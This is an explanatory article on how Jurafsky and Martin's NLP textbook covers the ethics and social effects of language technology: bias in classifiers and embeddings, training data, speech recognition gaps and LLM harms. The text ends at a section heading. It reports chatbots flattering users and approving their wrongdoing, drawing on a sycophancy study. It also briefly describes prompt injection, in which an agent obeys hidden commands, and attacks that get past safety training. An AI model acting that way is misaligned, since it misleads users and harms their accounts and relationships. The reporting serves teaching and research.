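# Dan Jurafsky's Textbook and Teaching on the Ethics and Social Effects of Language Technology

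## Who is Dan Jurafsky, and how did ethics enter his textbook?

Dan Jurafsky is a professor of linguistics and of computer science at Stanford University. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992, and his honours include a MacArthur Fellowship. In a biography, Jurafsky says his research and teaching focus on language models and related tools, including their uses in the social sciences and for "social good". He has written a popular book, *The Language of Food*.

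Dan Jurafsky and James H. Martin write *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Students also learn from the book what harm such systems can do. Over the past six years, they have moved that lesson from a late chapter on chatbots to the first chapter.

### A textbook in dated drafts

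The third edition of *Speech and Language Processing* has been unfinished for years. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) post dated drafts online for free, most recently on 19 August 2026. They answer the question of when they will finish with "Don't ask" on the book's home page. Because the text changes between releases, any claim about what the book contains needs a date. One example below shows a finding that they reported backwards and later corrected.

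The textbook is for undergraduates who know basic probability, some linear algebra and Python programming. The August 2026 draft has three volumes. Volume I covers large language models, from an introduction through post-training (training after the model has learned to predict text, meant to make it reason, follow instructions and avoid harm). A teacher can use this volume alone as a course. Volume II covers further tools such as search, machine translation and speech recognition. Volume III covers linguistic structure, including grammar, word roles and how conversations are structured.

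Other universities teach from this material. *Chatbots and Dialogue Systems* (Inkpen, 2021) adapts the chatbot chapter for a course at the University of Ottawa, and *LLM Data & Limitations* (Ren, 2026) is a University of Southern California lecture built mostly from Jurafsky's slides.

### Predicting the next word

Most people now meet language models as chatbots, but in the narrower technical sense, a language model is a system that gives a probability to each possible next word, and so can generate text. In the August 2026 draft, Jurafsky and Martin explain this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Words like "of" or "wasn't" are unlikely to come next.

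To produce text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, so "all" would come up about 44 times in 100. It adds the chosen word to the phrase, computes new probabilities, and repeats. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" from the original phrase is 0.44 × 0.77, or about one in three. Real systems follow the same procedure with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A large language model, or LLM, does this with a very large neural network trained on a very large collection of text. Answering a question is also prediction, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

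The textbook uses the same idea to explain how models become biased. A model that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" picks up some arithmetic. A model that repeatedly sees "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors only with men. It would learn this prejudice the same way it learns arithmetic, without anyone programming it in, and this links the book's technical chapters to its ethical ones.

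### The chatbot chapters of 2020 and 2021

By the end of 2020, the textbook's chatbot chapter had its own section on ethics. In the 30 December draft of that chapter, *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (chapter 24), Jurafsky and Martin (2020) placed the section after about thirty pages on how people converse and how to build programs that do. They began with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, as they still do in 2026, and went on to systems that abuse their users or demean social groups. Chatbots of that time answered by approximating the replies in their training conversations, so they reproduced insults in the data. Jurafsky and Martin cited Henderson and colleagues, who had found hate speech in standard dialogue datasets, especially those from Twitter and Reddit.

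They were more concrete about privacy than they would be a year later. In their example, someone at home tells a voice assistant to turn on the lights, then answers the phone and reads out a password, and the device records it all. Henderson's group had planted secrets, such as identification numbers, in a chatbot's training data. An attacker who typed the words that came before a secret could recover it with nearly 100% accuracy.

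The 2020 draft also misreports a study it cites. It states that chatbots gave more offensive replies when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she", but the study found the reverse.

By 29 December 2021, Jurafsky and Martin (2021) had corrected this in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*. They had also dropped the password story and the planted secrets, and begun the section with a new subject, dangerous medical advice. They seem to have been content with the result, since the January 2025 version is almost word for word the same.

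### The section as it stood in January 2025

In the 12 January 2025 draft of *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) open the section "Ethical Issues in Dialogue System Design" with user safety. People ask machines for medical advice, or type that they intend to hurt themselves, and a wrong answer can be life-threatening. Jurafsky and Martin cite *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018), in which participants put medical problems to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and decided what to do based on the answers. They report that many of the chosen actions would have led to harm or death if carried out. People still ask machines about their health, but the study is now dated. Its assistants were of an older kind than today's chatbots and worked mostly by filling in a fixed form with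 details such as a city, a date or an alarm time.

The textbook next discusses abuse and stereotypes, using the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was meant for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016). Microsoft already had a successful chatbot in China, Xiaoice, with 40 million users by the company's own count. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, some of whom seem to have set out to teach it racist language. It soon posted racial slurs, conspiracy theories and personal attacks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The textbook draws here on *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), which used the case to examine how users viewed the chatbot's personality and actions. WBUR's *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2023) later told the story as a cautionary tale.

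In the 2020 draft, Jurafsky and Martin had followed the story with an engineering lesson, credited to a 2017 paper by Wolf and colleagues, that designers must build systems that can withstand deliberate attacks by users. The lesson is sound but addresses only part of what went wrong. A chatbot can also learn harmful behavior from ordinary data without an attacker, which is why the "he" and "she" experiment matters.

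Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter. One composed its replies word by word, and the other chose them from a set of 500,000 existing remarks. The researchers then gave each chatbot 300,000 pairs of messages that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "dad" and "mom". In one pair, the message praised a man's cute laugh, and the reply called him "the sweetest". When the message said "she" instead, the reply called her cute but "kinda evil".

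Across the whole set, the composing chatbot gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male versions and 40.1% of the female ones. The other chatbot did so for 21.1% and 23.8%. Strongly negative replies were rare, but also more common for the female versions. The composing chatbot gave them to 1.15% of the female versions and 0.71% of the male ones, and the other chatbot showed a much smaller gap.

With so many pairs, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. The first number may be more startling, since a chatbot that gives offensive replies more than a third of the time is unpleasant for everyone. Software, rather than human readers, judged which replies were offensive, and both chatbots had learned conversation only from Twitter. The experiment shows that changing one word can expose a bias, and the method is still useful, but the percentages come from systems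 that nobody would release now.

The January 2025 passage on privacy is short. Assistants in the home may overhear private conversations. People tell a chatbot more when it is human-like, and they worry less about what they have shared. Developers who train on transcripts of conversations therefore have to remove personal details.

The last harm in the section concerns how companies present their products. They overwhelmingly gave their assistants female names, which the authors think likely perpetuates the stereotype of a subservient female servant. When users sexually harassed the assistants, most of the commercial ones dodged the remark or answered it positively, and few gave a clear rebuke. Both observations come from 2017 sources and describe the products of that time. As remedies, the authors discuss informed consent, value sensitive design (which considers benefits, harms and affected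 people from the start), and research on detecting toxic language, meaning hateful, abusive or harassing language.

### Why ELIZA keeps coming back

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, appears in all of these drafts. It imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back at them. The choice was shrewd because this role could hide the program's lack of knowledge. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that she has never heard of boats.

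ELIZA worked by substitution. Given "You hate me", it matched the pattern "you … me", took the word in between, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". Each rule was tied to a keyword, and each keyword had a rank. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains "I", with rank 0, and "everybody", with rank 5, so the program used the rule for "everybody" and printed "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind. If the program found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark in which the user had said "my".

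People became deeply involved with ELIZA. They held very personal conversations with it, and when Weizenbaum suggested that he might store the conversations, they immediately objected that this would violate their privacy. The best-known detail has changed slightly in the retelling. In 2020 and 2021, Jurafsky and Martin wrote that one member of Weizenbaum's staff would ask him to leave the room while she talked with ELIZA. By January 2025, they had changed this to "people" asking him to leave. Because the earlier version describes only one person, the story is weak evidence of how users in general behave.

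ELIZA understood nothing, and its users knew it was software, yet they confided in it anyway. The cause must lie largely in how people respond to conversation. In the 2025 chapter, Jurafsky and Martin support this with 1996 work by Reeves and Nass, who showed that people tend to treat computers socially even when they know they are dealing with computers. If so, better technology will not make the problem go away, and a more fluent chatbot may well make it worse. ELIZA also raised some of the first ethical questions in NLP, which led its creator to fight for social responsibility in computing.

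Between 2020 and January 2025, the story also moved from the end of an account of the algorithm to the chapter's opening pages, where it served as a reason to think carefully before deploying any chatbot.

### From chapter 24 to chapter 1

By January 2025 the chatbot chapter had become chapter 15. Students who wanted to know how language models work but weren't interested in chatbots could still skip it, including its ethics section.

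This had changed by the draft of 6 January 2026. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) discuss ethics and safety in chapter 7, *Large Language Models*, which explains what an LLM is and mentions ELIZA on its first page. Anyone learning the field's central technology would now come across ethics and safety, though only after six chapters of groundwork and another twenty pages on prompting, training and evaluation. They kept the medical-advice study and Tay, but now presented both as signs that the problems "predate large language models". They added newer worries, including false statements, emotional dependence and sycophancy (a model agreeing with its user too much or flattering them). The draft no longer included the passage on female-named assistants.

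In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin moved the discussion again, into a new opening chapter that they wrote for students and "other newcomers to the field". The reader meets ELIZA on page 2, before learning what a language model is. Next to it they list questions that practitioners should always ask themselves, including whom a system is for and "Should we work on this task, or a different one?" The second question is much easier to take seriously at the start of a course than after a term spent learning to do the task. The chapter ends with a full section called "Safety and Alignment" (alignment is the attempt to make language models act in line with human needs and values). It has a longer list of harms, to society as well as to users. More recent research on LLMs replaces Tay, the voice-assistant study and the "he" and "she" experiment, which makes the evidence more relevant but gives students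 less sense of how long these problems have existed.

A student who reads the August 2026 draft from the beginning will reach the ethics first. In 2020, that student would have had to read 23 chapters before getting to it. Teachers don't have to follow the book's order, though. Ren gave the lecture on the data and limitations of LLMs as the thirteenth of the spring 2026 course, and a colleague could leave chapter 1 until then or skip it.

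The old chatbot chapter has mostly been split up. The properties of human conversation have a chapter near the end of Volume III, and the form-filling systems have moved to a web appendix. Chapter 12 is due to cover agents, meaning LLMs that act in the world by calling other programs, but its title in the August 2026 contents list is followed by "not written yet". For now, readers have a section of about two pages in chapter 1, where they learn that agents have "great promise and also many potential safety risks" and see how one looks up a fact on the web.

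## How does the textbook explain bias in classifiers, word meanings and training data?

Jurafsky and Martin discuss harm not only in the opening chapter but also in the technical chapters, just after students have learned the method that causes it.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. In the draft of 6 January 2026, Jurafsky and Martin explain one kind, naive Bayes, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Their training set is five short, labeled film reviews. Three are negative: "just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy" and "no surprises and very few laughs". Two are positive: "very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer". The program has to label a sixth, "predictable with no fun".

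It ignores word order and simply counts. The negative reviews contain 14 words, the positive ones contain 9, and together they use 20 different words. From these counts the program estimates how probable each word is in each kind of review. It adds one to every count, because otherwise a word missing from one category would have a probability of zero there and wipe out all the other evidence. "Predictable" occurs once in the negative reviews, so its probability there is (1 + 1)/(14 + 20), or 2/34. It never occurs in the positive ones, which gives (0 + 1)/(9 + 20), or 1/29. "No" has the same two values, and "fun" has 1/34 and 2/29. The program drops "with", which is not in the training set. It then multiplies these numbers together, along with the share of reviews in each category:

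- Negative: 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34 ≈ 0.000061
- Positive: 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29 ≈ 0.000033

The negative score is nearly twice as high, so the program correctly labels the review negative.

This procedure does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that just happen to be there. If one of the negative reviewers had also mentioned a friend called Shaniqua, the name would have a probability of 2/36 in negative reviews and 1/30 in positive ones. Its presence in any text would then multiply the odds of a negative label by 5/3, even though no reviewer had criticized Shaniqua.

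### Changing only the name

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, compiled 8,640 sentences to test for this kind of effect in 219 systems that had taken part in a shared research task on predicting sentiment and the intensity of emotions. Some of the sentences differed only in a name. Jurafsky gives an example in his January 2025 lecture slides, *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, with "I talked to Shaniqua yesterday" and the same sentence with "Stephanie". The first name is common among African Americans and the second among European Americans. Neither sentence expresses any feeling, so each system should give both the same score.

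More than 75% of the systems tended to give higher intensity scores to sentences about one gender or one race, and the race biases were more widespread than the gender biases. According to Jurafsky and Martin, when a sentence contained an African American name, most of the systems rated it as less positive and detected more negative emotion in it. The average difference was under 3%, though for some systems it reached 34%.

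Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open how much a consistent difference of under 3% would matter in practice. It would rarely change the label on a single sentence, but it could matter more to someone averaging the scores of thousands of posts, because averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not consistent ones. Marketing and mental health researchers use sentiment tools widely, according to *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, and much of their work involves this kind of averaging. The percentages describe systems from 2018.

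### Harmless text that looks toxic

The toxicity detectors that online platforms use are also classifiers. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies from 2018 to 2021 in which widely used detectors flagged harmless sentences as toxic. Some merely mentioned women, blind people or gay people. Others contained features of African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

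The film-review arithmetic suggests how merely mentioning an identity can make a sentence score as toxic. If "gay" occurs in the training data mostly in insults, the word becomes evidence of toxicity, and a man who writes that he is gay gets a worse score. Bias against a dialect may come from the labels. People who don't know African American English may mistake a friendly remark for an abusive one, and a classifier trained on their labels will reproduce the mistake. Jurafsky and Martin add that bias may also come from ready-made parts, such as word lists, that developers build into a new system, or from the goal they train it for.

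The detector may therefore remove posts by the people it should protect. In *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, Jurafsky calls this censorship and adds that, less visibly, writers may learn to avoid the flagged words and so write less about themselves. Other classifiers can exclude the same people at an earlier step. Many language programs begin by checking whether a post is in English, and studies from 2017 found that this check worked less well for African American writers and for writers from India.

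High overall accuracy can hide such failures. In Jurafsky's example, 100 tweets in a million are about pie. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but useless, because it finds none of those 100 tweets. Similarly, a toxicity detector can do well on average while failing a small group badly.

As a partial remedy, Jurafsky and Martin recommend that developers publish a model card with each version of a model, an idea from a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues. On the card, the developers disclose:

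- the training algorithm and its settings
- where the training data came from, why they chose it and how they processed it
- the same details for the data they used to test the model
- the intended uses and users
- how well the model performs for different groups and in different settings

The final item would reveal differences between groups that don't appear in an overall accuracy figure, but only for groups the developers thought to test. A card also doesn't correct the problems it reports. Jurafsky and Martin admit here that the field has no general solution to these biases, and the same passage appears in *Logistic Regression*, a chapter dated 24 August 2025.

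### Word meanings as numbers

The naive Bayes program treats every word as unrelated to every other, so it can't apply what it learns about "great" to "superb". Embeddings remove this limitation by representing each word's meaning as a list of numbers, or vector, with similar vectors for words with similar meanings. The method builds on what linguists observed in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi" in their embeddings chapter of 24 August 2025. Someone who has never seen the word, but finds it near "garlic" and "rice", where "spinach" also appears, can guess that it is a leafy green.

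The simplest embeddings are counts. In an invented collection of text, "man" occurs 4 times near "office" and 3 times near "kitchen", so its vector is (4, 3). The vector for "woman" is (3, 4), and the vector for "programmer" is (2, 0). The dot product compares two words by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It is 4×2 + 3×0 = 8 for "man" and "programmer", and 3×2 + 4×0 = 6 for "woman" and "programmer".

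Dot products favour common words, which have larger counts. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the length of each vector, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

"Man" and "woman" both have length 5, and "programmer" has length 2. The cosine is therefore 8/10 = 0.8 for "man" and "programmer", and 6/10 = 0.6 for "woman" and "programmer". A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. With real counts from Wikipedia, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

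In the invented example, the stereotype appears as a difference in distance, with "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman". This can happen even if "programmer" and "man" never appear together, because both appear near "office". Deleting every sentence that says programmers are men would therefore not remove the stereotype.

Developers normally use shorter vectors, of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns from text. One such program, word2vec, starts with random numbers. When "apricot" appears near "jam", word2vec adjusts the numbers to bring the two words closer together and to move "apricot" away from a few random words, such as "Tolstoy". The numbers no longer have meanings as clear as "near the office". Cosine still works in the same way, though learned vectors can also have negative cosines, down to −1.

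### Stereotypes as distances

Vectors of this kind can solve simple analogies. Subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Jurafsky and Martin report that when Bolukbasi and colleagues did the same with "computer programmer" in 2016, using embeddings trained on news, the nearest occupation was "homemaker". The same embeddings also produced the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

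These examples may overstate the bias. Jurafsky and Martin explain a few pages earlier that the closest word to the result is usually one of the three words used to compute it, so researchers have to exclude those words. An analogy that starts from "doctor" therefore can't return "doctor", even if that is the closest match.

Caliskan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by comparing cosines directly. They tested whether embeddings contain the associations that psychologists measure in people using the Implicit Association Test. In one version of the test, people press one button for flowers and pleasant words, and another for insects and unpleasant words. They respond faster when a pairing matches their associations. Americans on average link African American names with unpleasant words more than they do European American names. In the embeddings, too, "Leroy" and "Shaniqua" had higher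 cosines with unpleasant words, and "Brad" and "Courtney" with pleasant ones.

Jurafsky and Martin use these findings to distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between groups. For example, software built on these embeddings might rank applications with women's names lower when an employer searches for programmers. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or ignores a social group, as when it treats African American names as unpleasant. The same bias can cause both harms. For example, a company that screened applicants' letters with a biased sentiment tool would demean some applicants and also deny them interviews.

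Embeddings can even exaggerate bias. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words became more gendered in the embeddings than in the training data. Some researchers have tried to correct this by changing the vectors so that "nurse" loses its link with women while "queen", which is female by definition, keeps it. Others have changed the training procedure. Both approaches reduce the bias, but Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of it remains in the distances between the corrected words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other jobs that people associate with women.

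### A century of stereotypes

The same property can be useful to historians. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Jurafsky and colleagues (2017) trained embeddings on American texts from different periods of the 20th and 21st centuries. For example, they measured how much closer words such as "librarian" and "carpenter" were to women's names than to men's in each period.

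The cosines that Garg and colleagues measured correlated with the actual percentages of women and of ethnic groups in those occupations. In a 1933 survey of stereotypes, participants had linked adjectives such as "industrious" and "superstitious" with Chinese people, and their answers correlated with the cosines between those adjectives and Chinese surnames in text from the 1930s. Words for competence, such as "smart" and "wise", were closer to male words than to female ones, but Jurafsky and Martin report that this gap has been shrinking slowly since 1960. Other stereotypes that Garg and colleagues measured grew stronger over the century.

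These checks are the best reason to trust the method, since nobody can survey the readers of 1910. The results still depend on which texts survive and who wrote them. They also depend on chance, because word2vec can produce different vectors from the same texts. Jurafsky and Martin advise researchers to train many sets of embeddings on random samples of the documents and average the results.

### What does "bias" mean?

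If the cosine similarities between word embeddings match employment records, then embeddings that place women near "librarian" are partly an accurate description of an unequal job market. They are good evidence for a historian but a bad basis for hiring decisions. Calling them "biased" doesn't identify which use is harmful or explain why.

Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach (2020) made a broader version of this complaint in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They surveyed 146 NLP papers on "bias" and found that the reasons given for the work were often vague or inconsistent. Many did not explain why the behaviour they studied was harmful, in what way, or to whom. The papers' methods also fitted their aims poorly. A paper might begin with unfair hiring, for example, and then measure only distances between words. Blodgett and her colleagues wanted researchers to state their judgements about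 harm openly and to learn from work outside NLP on language and social inequality.

Jurafsky and Martin cite this paper for their definitions of harm, and they partly meet its standard. In the passage on sentiment, they name the group affected and the stereotype that the systems reinforce. Their hiring example is weaker because they describe what such a system might do but cite no case in which it happened.

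In *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) still find conflicting definitions of bias and fairness, and they are uncertain how well methods for measuring and reducing bias work in general. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) tries to define representational harms more precisely. It builds on the philosophical idea that people perform actions by speaking, such as promising or insulting, and defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasure separately. A researcher who uses these definitions has to decide which of the three harms a test is meant to detect.

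### Where the training text comes from

Most of the text used to train open language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes snapshots of the web, each containing billions of pages. In the draft of 19 August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin raise three ethical and legal problems with using this data.

One issue with training data is copyright. Many of the books and other texts in these collections are protected, and American "fair use" law may or may not allow companies to train on them. Jurafsky and Martin consider the question of paying the creators unresolved. A policy brief listed on Jurafsky's profile page at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) warns that fair use "is not guaranteed" and calls for a mix of legal and technical measures.

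Training data also raises privacy problems. Web pages contain phone numbers and email addresses, and filters miss some of them. An attacker may then recover private details from the trained model, as an experiment with secrets planted in training data showed.

The third problem is that authors in the United States and other rich countries write a disproportionate share of the training text, so models tend towards their topics and points of view. The imbalance even affects how a model divides up words. English words mostly stay whole, but a 12-word German title by Einstein breaks into 27 pieces. Google's Gemini is trained on 140 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 119, out of about 7,000 in the world.

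Jurafsky and Martin want developers to keep asking where their data comes from, who created it, whether those people are paid fairly, and whether using it is acceptable. But outsiders can't check the answers for most commercial models, because the companies don't disclose how they train them.

Developers also filter the text for safety, often with the toxicity detectors described above. If these detectors wrongly flag African American English, for example, the model is trained on less of it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on filtered text were somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, presumably because they had seen fewer examples of it. A company that wants both a polite chatbot and an accurate toxicity detector may therefore need different training data for each. Developers can also correct a model's behaviour in post-training, but Jurafsky and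 Martin still call better filtering "an important open problem".

### Who gets an accurate transcript?

Jurafsky helped to measure how unevenly speech recognition programs turn spoken words into text. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The recordings came from five American cities and totaled nearly 20 hours. The researchers matched the recordings of Black and white speakers by age and gender.

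They scored each transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The average was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems showed a substantial gap.

The researchers concluded that the gap came from how the systems processed the sounds of speech, rather than from unfamiliar words or grammar, because it was just as large when people from both groups spoke identical phrases. They recommended training the systems on more varied recordings, including African American English. Hofmann and colleagues later found prejudice against the same dialect in language models that process text.

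In the August 2026 draft, Jurafsky and Martin cite studies from 2021 and 2024 that found transcription is also worse for older people and for speakers of regional dialects. They write elsewhere in the chapter that speech processing has "improved sharply", so the 2020 error rates are a poor guide to today's products, but better average performance does not guarantee that the gap between groups has closed. They list less paperwork for doctors among the technology's benefits. If the gap persists, doctors will have more errors to correct in some patients' notes than in others'.

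## What does the book now say about the harms of language models?

The main account of harm in the August 2026 draft takes up about two pages near the end of chapter 1, under the heading "Safety and Alignment". Jurafsky and Martin describe AI safety as the field that studies the harms AI systems may do and how to reduce them. For language models, they call this effort "alignment".

They then criticize their own term, alignment, as "a very underspecified concept", because it leaves open whose needs and values count and what happens when they conflict. A lonely teenager may want to talk to a chatbot at three in the morning, while her parents want her asleep and the company wants her to keep subscribing. A model could be aligned with any one of them and fail the others. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues for this objection and don't try to answer it. Instead they list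 harms, most of which people with quite different values would want to prevent.

### Harms to users

The list begins with emotional dependence. Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) described teenagers who lost sleep and strained their real-world relationships after growing attached to chatbots. Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. These findings don't establish cause and effect. Namvarpour's group studied teenagers' own Reddit posts, and teenagers without a problem had little reason to post. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

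The next harm is de-skilling, which means getting worse at a task by having a model do it. Jurafsky and Martin cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 in which users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, less confidence and less understanding of concepts. One of these, by Lee and colleagues, relied on office workers' self-reports. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring de-skilling as defined here, because they looked at what users did without the model. They found that these users gave up sooner.

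Models can also insult their users, discriminate against them (for example, because of their dialect) or generate demeaning stereotypes. In their post-training chapter of August 2025, Jurafsky and Martin write that Gehman and colleagues got hate speech from models in 2020 with entirely harmless prompts. The 2026 chapter names three standard tests for toxic language and stereotypes but gives no scores, so a student can't tell from it whether models have improved since 2020.

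Finally, language technology works less well for some groups. Besides the gaps in speech recognition, language models perform worse in languages other than English, presumably because English dominates their training data. Elsewhere in the chapter, Jurafsky and Martin draw on the philosopher John Rawls to suggest that developers could judge a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Yoruba, raising the English figure to 95% would improve its average but leave its score on this test at 50%.

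### Harms to society

The harms to society get less than half as much space. Criminals and other malicious people may use language models for cyberattacks, fraud, or biological or chemical weapons. The only source here is a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on attacks that get past a model's safety training. The paper is good evidence that safeguards can fail, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

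Training and running models takes a lot of energy and water, and Jurafsky and Martin note that new data centers are controversial in many places. They give no figures, and their two sources, from 2019 and 2021, predate the chatbots most people now use. They also cite economists who think the technology could displace many workers and expect it to concentrate wealth and power, because a few large companies control the largest models.

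The last harm Jurafsky and Martin cover is existential risk, which usually means the danger of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They devote one sentence to it, describing some people's worry that sufficiently advanced models may pursue goals of their own that conflict with human interests and cause "mass harm". They don't explain how a system trained to predict text might acquire such goals, or how likely experts think this is.

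Altogether they cite 19 works on harms to users, five on harms to society, and none on existential risk. One argument for these proportions is that researchers can run experiments on loneliness or flattery but not on extinction. But large-scale job loss is also partly a forecast, and it gets two citations. The book could easily have included a sentence or two on the arguments about existential risk, with a source for each side.

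Many of these problems get worse when the model is an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in text that the model will read, such as a web page. A chatbot that obeys might reveal a password, but an agent with access to the user's accounts might empty them. Jurafsky and Martin explain this clearly but cite no case.

### What flattery does to people

The evidence on sycophancy is among the strongest in the section, and Jurafsky helped gather it. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether models would accept false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, which is approval of the user's actions and self-image. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's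 right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people approved of what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' average approval rate was 48% higher. This apparently means percentage points, which would put the models' rate near 87%.

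The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so human approval was 0% by design. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

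The last set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Approval averaged 47%, but for this set and the advice requests, the researchers counted only replies that clearly took a side. For a typical model, this left 1,432 replies about harmful acts, so the approval rate across all replies to this set may be nearer one in ten.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. Each person read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

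Participants who received approval felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make other repairs, by 1.45 and 1.03 points for the imagined quarrels and 0.49 for the real ones. Of those who read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one. The real conflicts are the better guide to everyday use, and in those the willingness to make repairs was about 10% lower.

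The flattery worked just as well in a neutral, machine-like tone as in a warm one. It also worked equally well whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system, even though they trusted the supposed person more. A neutral tone or a "written by AI" label would therefore probably not protect anyone.

Jurafsky and Martin summarise the study as showing that one conversation with a sycophantic model made people "more antisocial". This is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The experiments compared approving replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Critical replies may therefore explain some of the difference, by making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do right after the conversation, and did not check whether they later apologised.

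Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to fix the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release.

### Designing with users in mind

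Jurafsky and Martin call the design of language models a "sociotechnical" problem, meaning that computer scientists can't solve it without considering economics, politics and society. For harms that arise in conversation, their first remedy is value sensitive design, which they already recommended in the January 2025 chatbot chapter.

Jurafsky and Martin say that designers should always measure the psychological effects of their models and test any sufficiently large change on people. Participants must give informed consent, and researchers should work with an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. The sycophancy study shows that such tests can reveal harm that users don't notice. Jurafsky and Martin cite two works on the design method, but no case in which it made a chatbot safer. They also don't explain who would make a company run the tests. Cheng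 and colleagues propose regulation for this.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Jurafsky and Martin explain post-training in more detail than any other remedy. In the August 2025 chapter, they trace part of the problem to the original training goal. A model learns to predict words, and it can do this well without being helpful or harmless.

Developers first correct this with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. It still predicts one token at a time, but developers train it only on the response. Some examples teach it to refuse. One pairs a question about how to obtain someone's social security number with a refusal and an explanation that doing so without consent is illegal.

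Adding safety examples to instruction tuning is the remedy with the best evidence in the book. Bianchi, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) collected harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, and used a language model to reword them and write safe answers. They checked the answers by hand and added the questions and answers to a large set of ordinary instructions. Training on as few as 500 safety examples made the models substantially less harmful. Jurafsky and Martin warn that models can still produce dangerous or false answers after instruction tuning, which is why developers add another stage of training.

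### Turning preferences into numbers

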